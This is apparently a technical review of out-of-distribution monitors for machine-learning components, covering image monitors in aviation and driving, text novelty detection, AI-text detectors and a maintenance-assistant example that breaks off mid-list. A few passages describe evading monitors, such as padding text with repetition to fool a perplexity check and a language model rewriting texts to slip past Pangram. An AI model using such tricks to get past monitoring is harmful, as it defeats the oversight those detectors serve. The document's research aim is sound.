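Two of the three monitors were little better than random rejection at catching errors. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 4.6%. Rejecting that many at random would catch 20.5% of the errors, a gain of 4.1%. The OOD monitor achieved a gain of 4.1%, against 3.9% for random rejection. Only the OMS monitor clearly did better than chance, with 4.0% against 2.1%. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught more errors but did not make the accepted outputs any more reliable.

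Dario and colleagues point out that combining the monitors gives nearly the sum of their separate gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The evidence is weak, because monitors that rejected images independently and at random would also reject few of the same images.

The limits helped the drone much more because its network's performance dropped more outside them. The runway network was right on 80% of the images inside the landing approach and 78% of those outside it. Rejecting the outside images will not make this network noticeably more accurate, but it can still be justified on the precautionary grounds discussed earlier.

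The OOD monitor also rejected more ordinary images than its design would suggest. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cut-off for each property. Even applied at both ends of all four properties, that cut-off should flag at most 8% of images that resemble the training set. The monitor flagged 19%. One likely reason is that 22 runways are too few to represent the surroundings of 79 others. The team concludes that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

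### Blur, fog and noise

For a second test, the team used software to corrupt the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three severities. The ODD monitor cannot detect such changes, so the team tested only the other two. These are some of the results for the OOD monitor:

| Images | Network's error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2% | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
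| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| Defocus blur, light | 24.6% | 7.3% | 17.3% | 26.7% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Noise, light | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% |
| Noise, heavy | 81.6% | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% |

The monitor rejected nearly every noisy image, even at the lightest noise level, where the network was still right about two-thirds of the time. Medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor rejected only 19.4% of those images, about the same share as without blur. It caught slightly fewer errors than random rejection would have.

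The perfect separation in DLR's tape experiment does not extend to every kind of blur. Defocus smooths edges away, and the monitor rejected every defocused image at medium severity and above. Frosted glass scatters neighbouring pixels, which may leave enough sharp changes to keep the edge measure in its normal range. At the highest severity, the monitor still caught most of the errors from frosted blur (28.4% out of 40.7%).

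The monitor rejected 95% of the images with heavy fog, although the network was right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. That argument is reasonable for fog, but it does not apply to ordinary conditions, where the monitor rejected about 19% of the network's correct outputs.

The OMS monitor had the opposite weakness. It was the most efficient of the three on ordinary images, but in heavy noise it caught errors on only 4.7% of the images, although the network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The team suggests running the OOD monitor first to remove obviously abnormal images, then using the OMS monitor for finer decisions about the rest.

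### A detector that can stop a car from braking

Rejecting an output is not always the cautious choice. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

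When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder compares that part of the image with the training data, and the car brakes only if the autoencoder accepts it. The autoencoder is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car stops hard for something that is not a person. If it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, however, it can stop the car from braking. The team considered missed pedestrians the more severe hazard, but one that the driver could still prevent by braking, whereas a driver would have no chance to counteract ghost braking.

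Independent testers used 158,066 images of objects and pedestrians within 80 metres:

| | Network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

SMIRK's requirements allowed false detections in at most 0.1% of images. The network alone exceeded that limit at 0.21%, and adding the out-of-distribution detector reduced the rate to 0.015%. The detector removed 307 false detections but also 2,762 correct ones, about nine for each false one. The rate of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within SMIRK's 7% limit.

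The test pedestrians were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, and about 92% of the correct detections that the autoencoder rejected were of the construction worker. He looked unfamiliar because the training data contained only three pedestrians, none of them in work clothes. Rejecting him was still wrong, since the stated domain included road workers. On an earlier test set with a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual, the autoencoder added only 20 misses within 80 metres.

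Once the detector has flagged an object, SMIRK also ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so one false alarm is enough to prevent braking. But in the main system tests, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK did not brake for any of the non-pedestrian objects.

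Borg and colleagues also found that one detector could not cover the whole domain. Their first version examined the entire image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object took up too little of the image to affect the score much. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, so it no longer checks the whole scene. They also switch it off at distances below 10 metres, where scores were unreliable because the training data had few close-up images.

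The unfamiliar objects were cubes, cones, spheres and pyramids on an almost unchanging simulated road. A detector that rejects all of them might do much worse with a deer or a fallen branch. The team acknowledges that the simulator severely limits the variety of non-pedestrian objects.

### Ten seconds to recognise a change of season

A monitor for weather or season has time to examine many images, because these conditions last. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, took a network that labels every pixel of a road scene and added a second output that reconstructs the image. They trained both outputs on 2,392 simulated images of roads at dawn. They tested with 1,775 dawn images from other drives and 13,921 images with different seasons, weather or light.

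The familiar images mostly had a reconstruction quality of 18 to 22 decibels, where higher is better, and the unfamiliar ones mostly 13 to 20. No threshold could separate single images in the range where the groups overlapped. Averaging the quality over 50 images separated the groups completely. At five images a second, collecting 50 takes 10 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 280 metres.

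The perfect separation depends on every image in a group coming from the same condition. If a car drives into fog, the average at first includes clear images, so detection could take longer. The domain was also artificially narrow, since an ordinary summer day counted as unfamiliar.

The network labelled pixels much less accurately outside its domain, so detecting the change would be useful. However, an image's reconstruction quality did not predict the network's accuracy on it. Among the unfamiliar images, accuracy tended to fall slightly as reconstruction improved.

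### Real roads in other places

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) took three pixel-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities, and tested them on other collections of real photographs from Germany, the United States and Israel. For each pixel, they measured the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and its typical output for the predicted class, and rejected the pixel if the distance was too large.

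The researchers invented a requirement that the remaining pixels reach an IoU of at least 85% and that at least half of the pixels remain. The table shows the results for the network that did best outside Cityscapes. AUROC here measures how well the distance separated wrong pixels from right ones.

| Photographs | IoU without rejection | AUROC | Pixels left at 85% IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 81% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
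| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 75% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 69% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

The monitor could meet the requirement in Karlsruhe by rejecting a few pixels, but on the American and Israeli roads it would have had to reject almost all of them. The distance also became worse at finding errors as the network made more of them. For one of the other networks, a stricter threshold sometimes lowered accuracy on the remaining pixels because it removed more correct pixels than incorrect ones.

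These figures are somewhat optimistic, since Henriksson and colleagues fitted the range of thresholds to each image separately, which a car could not do while driving. But some of the apparent errors may come from the datasets. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, and some BDD100K cameras do not point straight ahead. A developer could still use the results to restrict the stated domain, since they give some support for using the best network in Karlsruhe but none for using it in the United States.

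The experiment also showed that performance in familiar conditions is a poor predictor of performance elsewhere. The network that scored best on new Cityscapes images, with an IoU of 82%, scored 47% on the American roads, ten percentage points below the network in the table.

### Trials in 2026

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 with three laser scanners and four cameras in a box on its roof. One monitor compares the output of a camera-based network with that of a laser-based one. When a poster entered the zone the car must keep clear, the two outputs were inconsistent and the car made an emergency stop. A separate anomaly monitor looks for camera scenes that were absent from the network's development. In the trial, it also triggered an emergency stop and started a recording, which developers can use to extend the training data.

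This trial went further than DLR's flights because the flags controlled the vehicle. But it was a qualitative demonstration and does not establish how often the monitors would stop the car unnecessarily. An emergency stop is also a questionable response to an unfamiliar scene on a motorway, where other cars may be close behind.

Two other papers from 2026 compare detection methods on larger datasets. *AD4AD* (2026) tested eight methods for finding unfamiliar objects in AnoVox, a collection of synthetic road scenes. It reports that the methods transfer well to roads and that a small one, Tiny-Dinomaly, matched full-sized versions at locating objects while using a fraction of the memory.

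*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) presents a monitor for a component that predicts where other road users will go. The tests used real recordings from American, Chinese and Singaporean roads, but modelled the effects of hazards such as snow, sensor failures and emergency vehicles cutting in. The monitor adds up evidence over time, and the paper compares methods by their detection delay at the same false alarm rate. This measure is more useful than AUROC for designing a fallback.

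### Natural and artificial novelty

Hodge and colleagues list faults in the system, changes in the environment and biased sampling among the causes of covariate shift. Experimenters can simulate a fault or a change in the weather, but they can hardly simulate the gaps that biased sampling leaves in their own training data, because they do not know where the gaps are.

| Experiment | Recordings | Unfamiliar conditions |
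|---|---|---|
| DLR, domain limits | Real | Heights, speeds and camera angles chosen by the team |
| DLR, novelty detector | Real | Tape on the lens |
| Runway detector | Synthetic | Positions outside the approach, software corruption |
| SMIRK | Simulated | Geometric objects |
| Sämann and Gross | Simulated | Seasons, weather and light |
| Henriksson and colleagues | Real | Other places and cameras |
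| *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring* | Real | Modelled hazards |

Of the experiments in the table, only the one by Henriksson and colleagues tested a broad natural change that nobody had designed for the test, and its monitor did badly on the photographs farthest from the training data. DLR's flights also included real changes, but the team chose them to break limits it had already written down. The dataset used in the runway experiment includes real landing footage, which the team left out because the network had been trained only on synthetic images. A network in service would face that change from synthetic to real images.

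In the SMIRK experiment, a simulated construction worker who had not been added as a novelty caused more wrong rejections than everything else in the test combined. The worker had accidentally tested a gap in the training data.

The experiments also provide less evidence about missed novelties than the number of images suggests. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 independent cases, but the 33,180 images in the corrupted runway test cover only 15 combinations of corruption and severity, and DLR's taped flight is a single case regardless of how many photographs the camera took.

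## How well detection works on text

DLR's novelty detector could measure brightness and edges without recognising anything in a photograph. Text has no equally simple properties that reveal an unfamiliar subject. A monitor can check a message's length, language or share of misspelt words, but a request for medical advice sent to a banking assistant may be normal in all of these respects.

Text also changes in discrete steps. A language model divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A photograph can become slightly darker, but a token can only be replaced by another, and a single replacement can take a request out of the domain. For example, an assistant may be able to handle "send my text message" but not "read my text message". Two requests can also mean the same thing but share hardly any words. Length varies too, so a detector has to produce a single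 score for a text of three tokens or three thousand.

### Perplexity

A language model estimates the probability of each token from the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. The product shrinks with every token, so by this measure a long, ordinary message would seem more novel than a short, strange one. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the *T* tokens:

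PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Less predictable text has higher perplexity, so perplexity can serve as a novelty score.

Predictable text can still be outside the domain. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset, usually called CLINC150, of requests to a digital assistant. Two of the requests appear below with invented probabilities, counting each word as one token. The assistant can edit to-do lists but cannot look up sports results.

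| Request | In the domain? | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuke all items on my todo list | Yes | 0.00001, 0.05, 0.01, 0.3, 0.2, 0.02, 0.9 | 41 |
| how are my sports teams doing | No | 0.1, 0.2, 0.05, 0.02, 0.5, 0.4 | 7.9 |

The supported request gets a much higher novelty score, mainly because people rarely use "nuke" about a list. If the first word had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be about 11. Training the model further on the assistant's own requests would make "todo list" more predictable, but it could also make "how are my" more predictable, since supported requests may start that way too. The image models that assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to animals had the same weakness.

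### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tested when perplexity works and when a classifier's confidence works better. They divided text features into semantic ones, which help predict the label, and background ones, which do not. In a positive film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. A background shift, such as a change from film reviews to book reviews, is a kind of covariate shift.

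The team trained a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the familiar texts and used its perplexity as one novelty score. The other score was low confidence in a classifier built on RoBERTa, a model of similar size that learned language by filling in missing words. They compared the two on 14 pairs of datasets, including these:

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
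|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | No correct label |
| Four kinds of encyclopedia entry | Ten other kinds | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | No correct label |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Background | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
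| Sentence pairs (RTE) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Background | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |

Confidence did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. Arora and colleagues attribute this to what each model learns. Background features don't help a classifier predict the label, so a change in them hardly affects its confidence. A language model has to predict every word, including words irrelevant to the label.

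The last column gives a reason not to dismiss confidence on background shifts, because it failed mostly on those that did the classifier little harm. On the five of the 12 pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, the AUROC of confidence was between 0.756 and 0.859. On the other seven, where accuracy fell less or rose, it was never above 0.671. Perplexity would have flagged nearly all the Yelp reviews, although the classifier was slightly more accurate on them than on the film reviews it had learned from. Those flags would still be correct if developers had validated the component only on film reviews.

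Confidence can even rise on unfamiliar text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports that some detectors did worse than chance on the same change from SST-2 to Yelp. The paper suggests that the classifier is more certain on Yelp reviews because they are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion. The paper's detector, BLOOD, examines how a network transforms a text from one layer to the next. It did best on this background shift but poorly on a semantic one.

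The two simpler scores, perplexity and confidence, both had trouble with small edits. On film reviews that people had changed as little as possible to reverse the opinion, AUROC was 0.535 for perplexity and 0.637 for confidence. In another test, a program created contradictory sentence pairs by swapping a word for its opposite. The second sentence repeated most of the first, which made it easy to predict. The AUROC of perplexity fell to 0.045, meaning that it ranked an altered pair as more familiar than an ordinary one about 95% of the time. Adding "and true is true" five times to a sentence had a similar effect, with an AUROC of 0.196. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get past a monitor based on perplexity.

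### Requests an assistant does not support

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 because most earlier datasets of requests had a correct label for every entry. It contains 22,500 requests covering 150 supported actions, or "intents", in areas such as banking, travel and cooking. Another 1,200 requests are out of scope. Some came from workers who misunderstood which action to request. The rest came from workers who received prompts on other topics, though about 31% of the requests those prompts produced turned out to be in scope.

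The out-of-scope requests are realistic because they resemble the supported ones in style and often in topic. For example, one asks the assistant to create a contact for "mom", although texting her is a supported action. In 2019, a classifier built on BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, identified the right action for about 96% of supported requests. It caught only 52% of out-of-scope requests when it flagged those on which its confidence fell below a threshold. The best system caught 66%, after training with 250 out-of-scope examples.

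These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they partly reflect the choice of threshold. The validation data contained 3,000 supported requests and only 100 out-of-scope ones, so a threshold chosen for the best overall score would probably favour accepting requests. Larson and colleagues considered it worse to miss an out-of-scope request, which gets a completely wrong response, than to raise a false alarm, which only makes the user try again. By that reasoning, a threshold that rejected more requests would have been better.

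Two years later, in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues compared scores on the same dataset without training on out-of-scope examples. They first trained RoBERTa to recognise the 150 actions. They then converted each request into an embedding, the text equivalent of an image's feature vector, and measured its Mahalanobis distance to the average embedding of the nearest action.

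| Method | AUROC | Out-of-scope requests accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, classifier confidence | 0.915 | 43.9% |
| Ratio of two small language models | 0.914 | 39.9% |
| RoBERTa, classifier confidence | 0.971 | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 7.3% |

A detector from 2021 could catch about 93% of the out-of-scope requests while wrongly flagging 5% of supported ones. Some of the misses were labelling errors. A request for today's weather forecast was labelled out of scope, although the weather was among the 150 supported actions. Other misses were real mistakes on requests close to a supported action. The detector accepted a request to read a friend's text message, for example, when the assistant could send messages but not read them.

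Such close pairs had a large effect on results for another dataset, SNIPS, which has only seven actions. The researchers repeatedly chose some of these at random to treat as unfamiliar. FPR95 averaged 11.2% but varied widely between choices, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, because performance dropped whenever one of two similar actions was treated as familiar and the other as unfamiliar. One such pair was searching for a film screening and searching for a creative work.

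### Near-perfect results on easy pairs

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, reported even better results with less work. They used RoBERTa as released, without fine-tuning (further training on the task's own data). They computed embeddings for posts from 20 internet newsgroups, then measured how far texts from seven other datasets were from those posts. With Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 was 0% for six of the seven datasets and 1.2% for the last, a collection of film reviews. After ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup topics, the same method had an FPR95 between 8.7% and 28.5%.

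The released model grouped texts by source, with newsgroup posts in one cluster and each other dataset in its own. Fine-tuning split the newsgroup cluster by topic, and unfamiliar texts then fell between the topic clusters.

The results reversed when the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from one source. Uppaal and colleagues divided a collection of news items into two sets of topics and treated one set as unfamiliar:

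| Detector | AUROC | Unfamiliar news accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 93.9% |
| Released model, nearest neighbours | 0.816 | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, Mahalanobis distance | 0.877 | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuned model, nearest neighbours | 0.925 | 46.5% |

Much of the near-perfect performance therefore comes from the choice of datasets. Newsgroup posts differ from image captions or short commands in length, layout and vocabulary, so a detector can separate them without any information about the topic. The released model detected every request in CLINC150, one of the seven datasets, because the familiar texts were newsgroup posts rather than other requests to the same assistant. Difficulty depends on both the familiar and the unfamiliar texts, so a claim that a detector "works on CLINC150" means little unless it also names the familiar texts.

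Arora and colleagues tested how easily the familiar and unfamiliar texts in each pair could be told apart. They trained a simple classifier on word counts, using labelled examples of both. Its AUROC was 0.720 on the news topics but at least 0.967 on all 12 background shifts, so vocabulary alone was enough to tell the background-shift datasets apart. When word counts separate a test pair that well, a detector's success on the pair is not evidence that it recognises meaning.

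Arora and colleagues also doubt that such tests are realistic, because users usually know what a system is for. A customer seldom sends a banking assistant a film review but may well ask about a type of account the bank doesn't offer. The news experiment is closer to the second case, and the best detector in it missed nearly half of the unfamiliar texts.

A developer could combine the two approaches, using the released model to detect texts from a different source and the fine-tuned one to detect new topics. This would require running a second network and would add its false alarms to those of the first.

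### Larger models and prompts

RoBERTa has about 100 million to 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) repeated this kind of test with embeddings from LLaMA, a family of much larger models. Without fine-tuning, models of every size were nearly perfect at detecting unfamiliar texts from very different sources, but only the largest, with 65 billion parameters, did satisfactorily on similar texts. Fine-tuning improved the results on similar texts significantly, as it had with RoBERTa, but they remained harder to detect than very different ones.

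Large models also revived the idea of comparing two language models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) scores a text by the ratio of its probability under a general model to its probability under the same model after fine-tuning on the familiar texts. Expressed as an average per token, the score is

*s*(*x*) = log PPL_fine-tuned(*x*) − log PPL_general(*x*)

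Suppose fine-tuning lowers the perplexity of the request to "nuke" the to-do list from 41 to 12 but that of the sports question only from 7.9 to 7.5. The scores are then −1.23 and −0.05, so the sports question correctly counts as more novel. Both models assign low probability to an odd word and high probability to fluent English, so these effects largely cancel out and the score mostly reflects how much the familiar data helped. The older version in Podolskiy and colleagues' comparison used two small networks and was no better than word counts. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2024 survey, lists the ratio alongside embeddings from fine-tuned models such as LLaMA as the newer approaches.

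The most direct method is to ask a language model whether a request is in scope. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a typical prompt, which explains the task, lists the possible actions, defines an "out-of-scope" label, and supplies the earlier turns of the conversation and the latest message. The model then returns either an action or the out-of-scope label, without training on examples.

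Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, prompted Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on CLINC150. It scored 88.5 on recognising the actions, against 89.1 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a difference that could easily be chance. It caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, much better than the 2019 results but below the 93% for Mahalanobis distance in 2021. Those two percentages are directly comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. A prompted model that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust, so developers have to reword the prompt to change the balance between missed out-of-scope requests and false alarms.

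Prompting has a clearer advantage when the domain changes. In the same paper, a classifier trained on one application's actions scored 0% on a new application's actions, while the prompted model scored about 94% on both applications. With a prompted model, developers can redefine the domain by editing a list, although they still need to test the new domain. However, the fine-tuned RoBERTa was about a thousand times faster and cheaper.

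### Summaries and translations

Systems that write text have no fixed set of classes, so a detector cannot measure the distance to the nearest class. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted distance-based detection to two such systems, a summariser trained on BBC news stories and an English-to-French translator. A common failure of the summariser on CNN articles was to produce the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

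Their method is a version of relative Mahalanobis distance and has four steps:

1. The network computes a vector for each token of the input, and the detector averages these vectors into one input embedding *z*. It does the same with the tokens of the output.
2. The developers fit a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of the training texts.
3. They fit a second Gaussian to a broad background collection, such as ordinary web pages.
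4. The detector subtracts the squared Mahalanobis distance to the background from the distance to the training texts:

*s*(*z*) = *d*²_training(*z*) − *d*²_background(*z*)

If an article's squared distance is 900 from the training texts and 950 from the web pages, its score is −50, and it counts as relatively familiar. If the score used only the distance from the training texts, a long or unusual BBC story could seem novel just because it is far from the average of any collection.

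The table shows the AUROC for several kinds of unfamiliar text:

| Task and unfamiliar texts | Perplexity of output | Input distance alone | Input distance relative to background | Output distance relative to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Summaries: 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Summaries: stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
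| Translation: computing texts | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.951 |
| Translation: legal texts | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.355 |

Subtracting the background distance improved detection on all but the legal texts, which no method detected. Nearly half of the distinct words in those texts also appeared in the training data. The failure did little harm, because the legal texts were among those the system translated best.

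Ren and colleagues then checked how well the scores predicted the quality of the output. They measured translation quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric, and had people rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a score ranks the outputs exactly by quality and 0 if there is no relation. The distance is that of the input for translation and of the output for summaries.

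| Score | Summaries, familiar | Summaries, all | Translations, familiar | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Distance relative to background | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

On familiar BBC articles, novelty was almost unrelated to summary quality. It became useful only when the test included other kinds of text, where it could identify whole groups that the system handled badly. Perplexity predicted quality fairly well on familiar articles, but its correlation with quality fell to 0.068 on one set of chat conversations. Combining the two gave the best results on the mixed data, which supports the earlier case for running a novelty detector and an error monitor together. Even so, the combined score had a τ of about 0.4, which means it put roughly 30% of pairs in the wrong order, ignoring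 ties.

The combined score was still useful for deciding when to withhold an output. As Ren and colleagues made the summariser withhold more, it withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chats first. It withheld almost no summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it was withholding about 30% of all summaries.

### Averages that hide strange tokens

In *AP-OOD* (February 2026), Hofmann, Huber and colleagues identified a flaw in this approach and reran most of the tests. Averaging the token vectors can discard the information that makes a text unfamiliar. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot tell them apart.

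AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction *w* and gives each token *z* a weight proportional to exp(*β* × *w*ᵀ*z*), where *β* controls how strongly the weights differ. With *w* = (1, 1) and *β* = 1, the familiar tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and their average moves to about (0.96, 0.96). The unfamiliar tokens still get equal weights, so their average stays at (0, 0). The full method learns many directions and adds up the differences from the training texts.

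On summaries, this method reduced the average FPR95 across four unfamiliar datasets to 4.7%, from 27.8% for the best earlier method. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, its FPR95 was 12.9%, compared with 92.2% for Mahalanobis distance on plain averages. The comparison covers only methods that use familiar texts alone. A simple classifier by Ren and colleagues that also used background texts had already reached an AUROC of 0.997 on the same articles, so the advance matters most to developers without suitable background texts.

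Translation remained difficult, with a best average FPR95 of 70.4%, down from 77.1%. One of the "unfamiliar" datasets was a standard set of news sentences, and AP-OOD still accepted at least 94% of them. A single sentence gives a detector much less information than an article, and news sentences may not differ meaningfully from the training data.

The two papers report very different results for perplexity in translation. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.343 on computing texts and 0.359 on film subtitles, both worse than chance. Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.913 on both. Hofmann and colleagues explain that perplexity should work better for translation than for summaries because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. That does not explain why the results differed between the two translation systems, which had the same basic design and training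 corpus. One difference is that Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. A developer therefore cannot rely on a published perplexity result, even for the same task and data, and has to measure it on the system that will go into service.

### Confidence on unfamiliar writing

A monitor based on confidence works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. Detectors of AI-written text, which are classifiers that label a text as human or machine writing, provide a recent test. They are regularly used on subjects and writing styles that their developers did not cover.

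Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa to distinguish human from machine-generated text on nine kinds of writing and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for all ten kinds. The tests covered 10,000 texts, half of them by people. The classifier gave one of the two labels a probability of at least 95% for 99.4% of the texts, but only 69% of those labels were correct. It labelled 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts as machine-generated with a probability of at least 95%.

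A monitor that rejected answers below 95% confidence would have stopped at most about 60 of more than 3,000 errors, because only about 60 texts fell below that threshold. The tests by Arora and colleagues were more encouraging, because confidence at least partly reflected losses in accuracy. Both teams used RoBERTa classifiers, so a developer cannot assume from the type of network that confidence will fall when accuracy does.

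The classifier's scores still helped separate machine from human writing on the unfamiliar kinds, with an average AUROC of 0.934, so machine texts usually scored even higher than the human texts it wrongly flagged. A much higher threshold could have separated many of them, but finding it would require human texts from the new field. When Shen and colleagues adapted the classifier with ten labelled examples of each type and combined the adapted version with the original, the share of machine texts caught rose from 59% to 69%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

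Commercial detectors have similar problems with new models. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested the detector Pangram after the release of GPT-5.4. Pangram was nearly perfect on older models but labelled only 34% of the new model's texts as written or assisted by AI. Changes in human writing also cause errors. A word-frequency method that the team trained on scientific abstracts from 2010 estimated that language models had written 15.1% of sentences in abstracts from 2020. The true share was presumably close to zero, but scientists had changed how they wrote over those ten years.

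The same paper shows that a monitor can detect more by examining many texts together. When a language model rewrote texts to evade Pangram, Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. A detector that retrained itself on the unlabelled texts it received caught 93% of the rewritten ones. It worked because texts from one source resemble each other, even when no single text is suspicious. The method helps only if enough similar texts arrive at about the same time.

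### Results by type of shift

The table lists the best result for each type of shift among the methods compared in one paper. Except for AP-OOD, the results date from 2021 to 2023 and come from models much smaller than those now in wide use.

| Type of shift | Best method | Result | Difficulty of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts to other datasets | Mahalanobis distance, no fine-tuning (Uppaal and colleagues) | FPR95 of 0% to 1.2% | Very easy: length, layout and vocabulary all differ |
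| Film reviews to business reviews | Perplexity (Arora and colleagues) | AUROC 0.987 | Easy: word counts separate the two |
| BBC articles to CNN and Daily Mail | AP-OOD, using familiar texts only (Hofmann and colleagues) | FPR95 of 12.9% | Moderate: same kind of text, different publishers |
| Supported to unsupported requests | Mahalanobis distance after fine-tuning (Podolskiy and colleagues) | FPR95 of 7.3% | Moderate to hard: same style, often similar topics |
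| Known to new topics in one news collection | Nearest neighbours after fine-tuning (Uppaal and colleagues) | FPR95 of 46.5% | Hard: only the topic differs |
| Translation of sentences from other fields | AP-OOD (Hofmann and colleagues) | Average FPR95 of 70.4% | Hard: short texts, some close to the training data |
| Film reviews with the opinion reversed | Classifier confidence (Arora and colleagues) | AUROC 0.637 | Very hard: a few words differ |

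## Keeping a narrow language-model application within its declared domain

An airline that gives its mechanics a language model can state what the model is for, which makes the model easier to monitor than a general chatbot. Suppose an assistant answers questions about the wheels and brakes of one aircraft type. A search program finds passages in the maintenance manual that match the question, and the language model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The airline might declare the following domain:

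| Parameter | Declared domain | How a monitor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Wheels, tyres and brakes of one aircraft type | By interpreting the request |
| Documents | Maintenance manual, revision 42 | By comparing version numbers |
| Language | English | With language-identification software |
| Request type | Look up a value or limit, or list the steps of a procedure | By interpreting the request |

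The developers tested the assistant on 500 questions about values and limits and 300 about procedures. In every case, a single passage of revision 42 contained the answer. They also confirmed that the assistant declined 200 questions that the manual does not answer. Mechanics then send six requests:

1. "What is the torque for the main-wheel axle nut?"
2. "Write a Python script to rename my holiday photos."
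3. Request 1 in German.
4. "What is the axle-nut torque after service bulletin 118?" The bulletin, a manufacturer's notice about a modification, is not among the assistant's documents.
5. "What is the wear limit for carbon brakes when one brake is deactivated?" One passage gives the limit, and another gives the correction for a deactivated brake.
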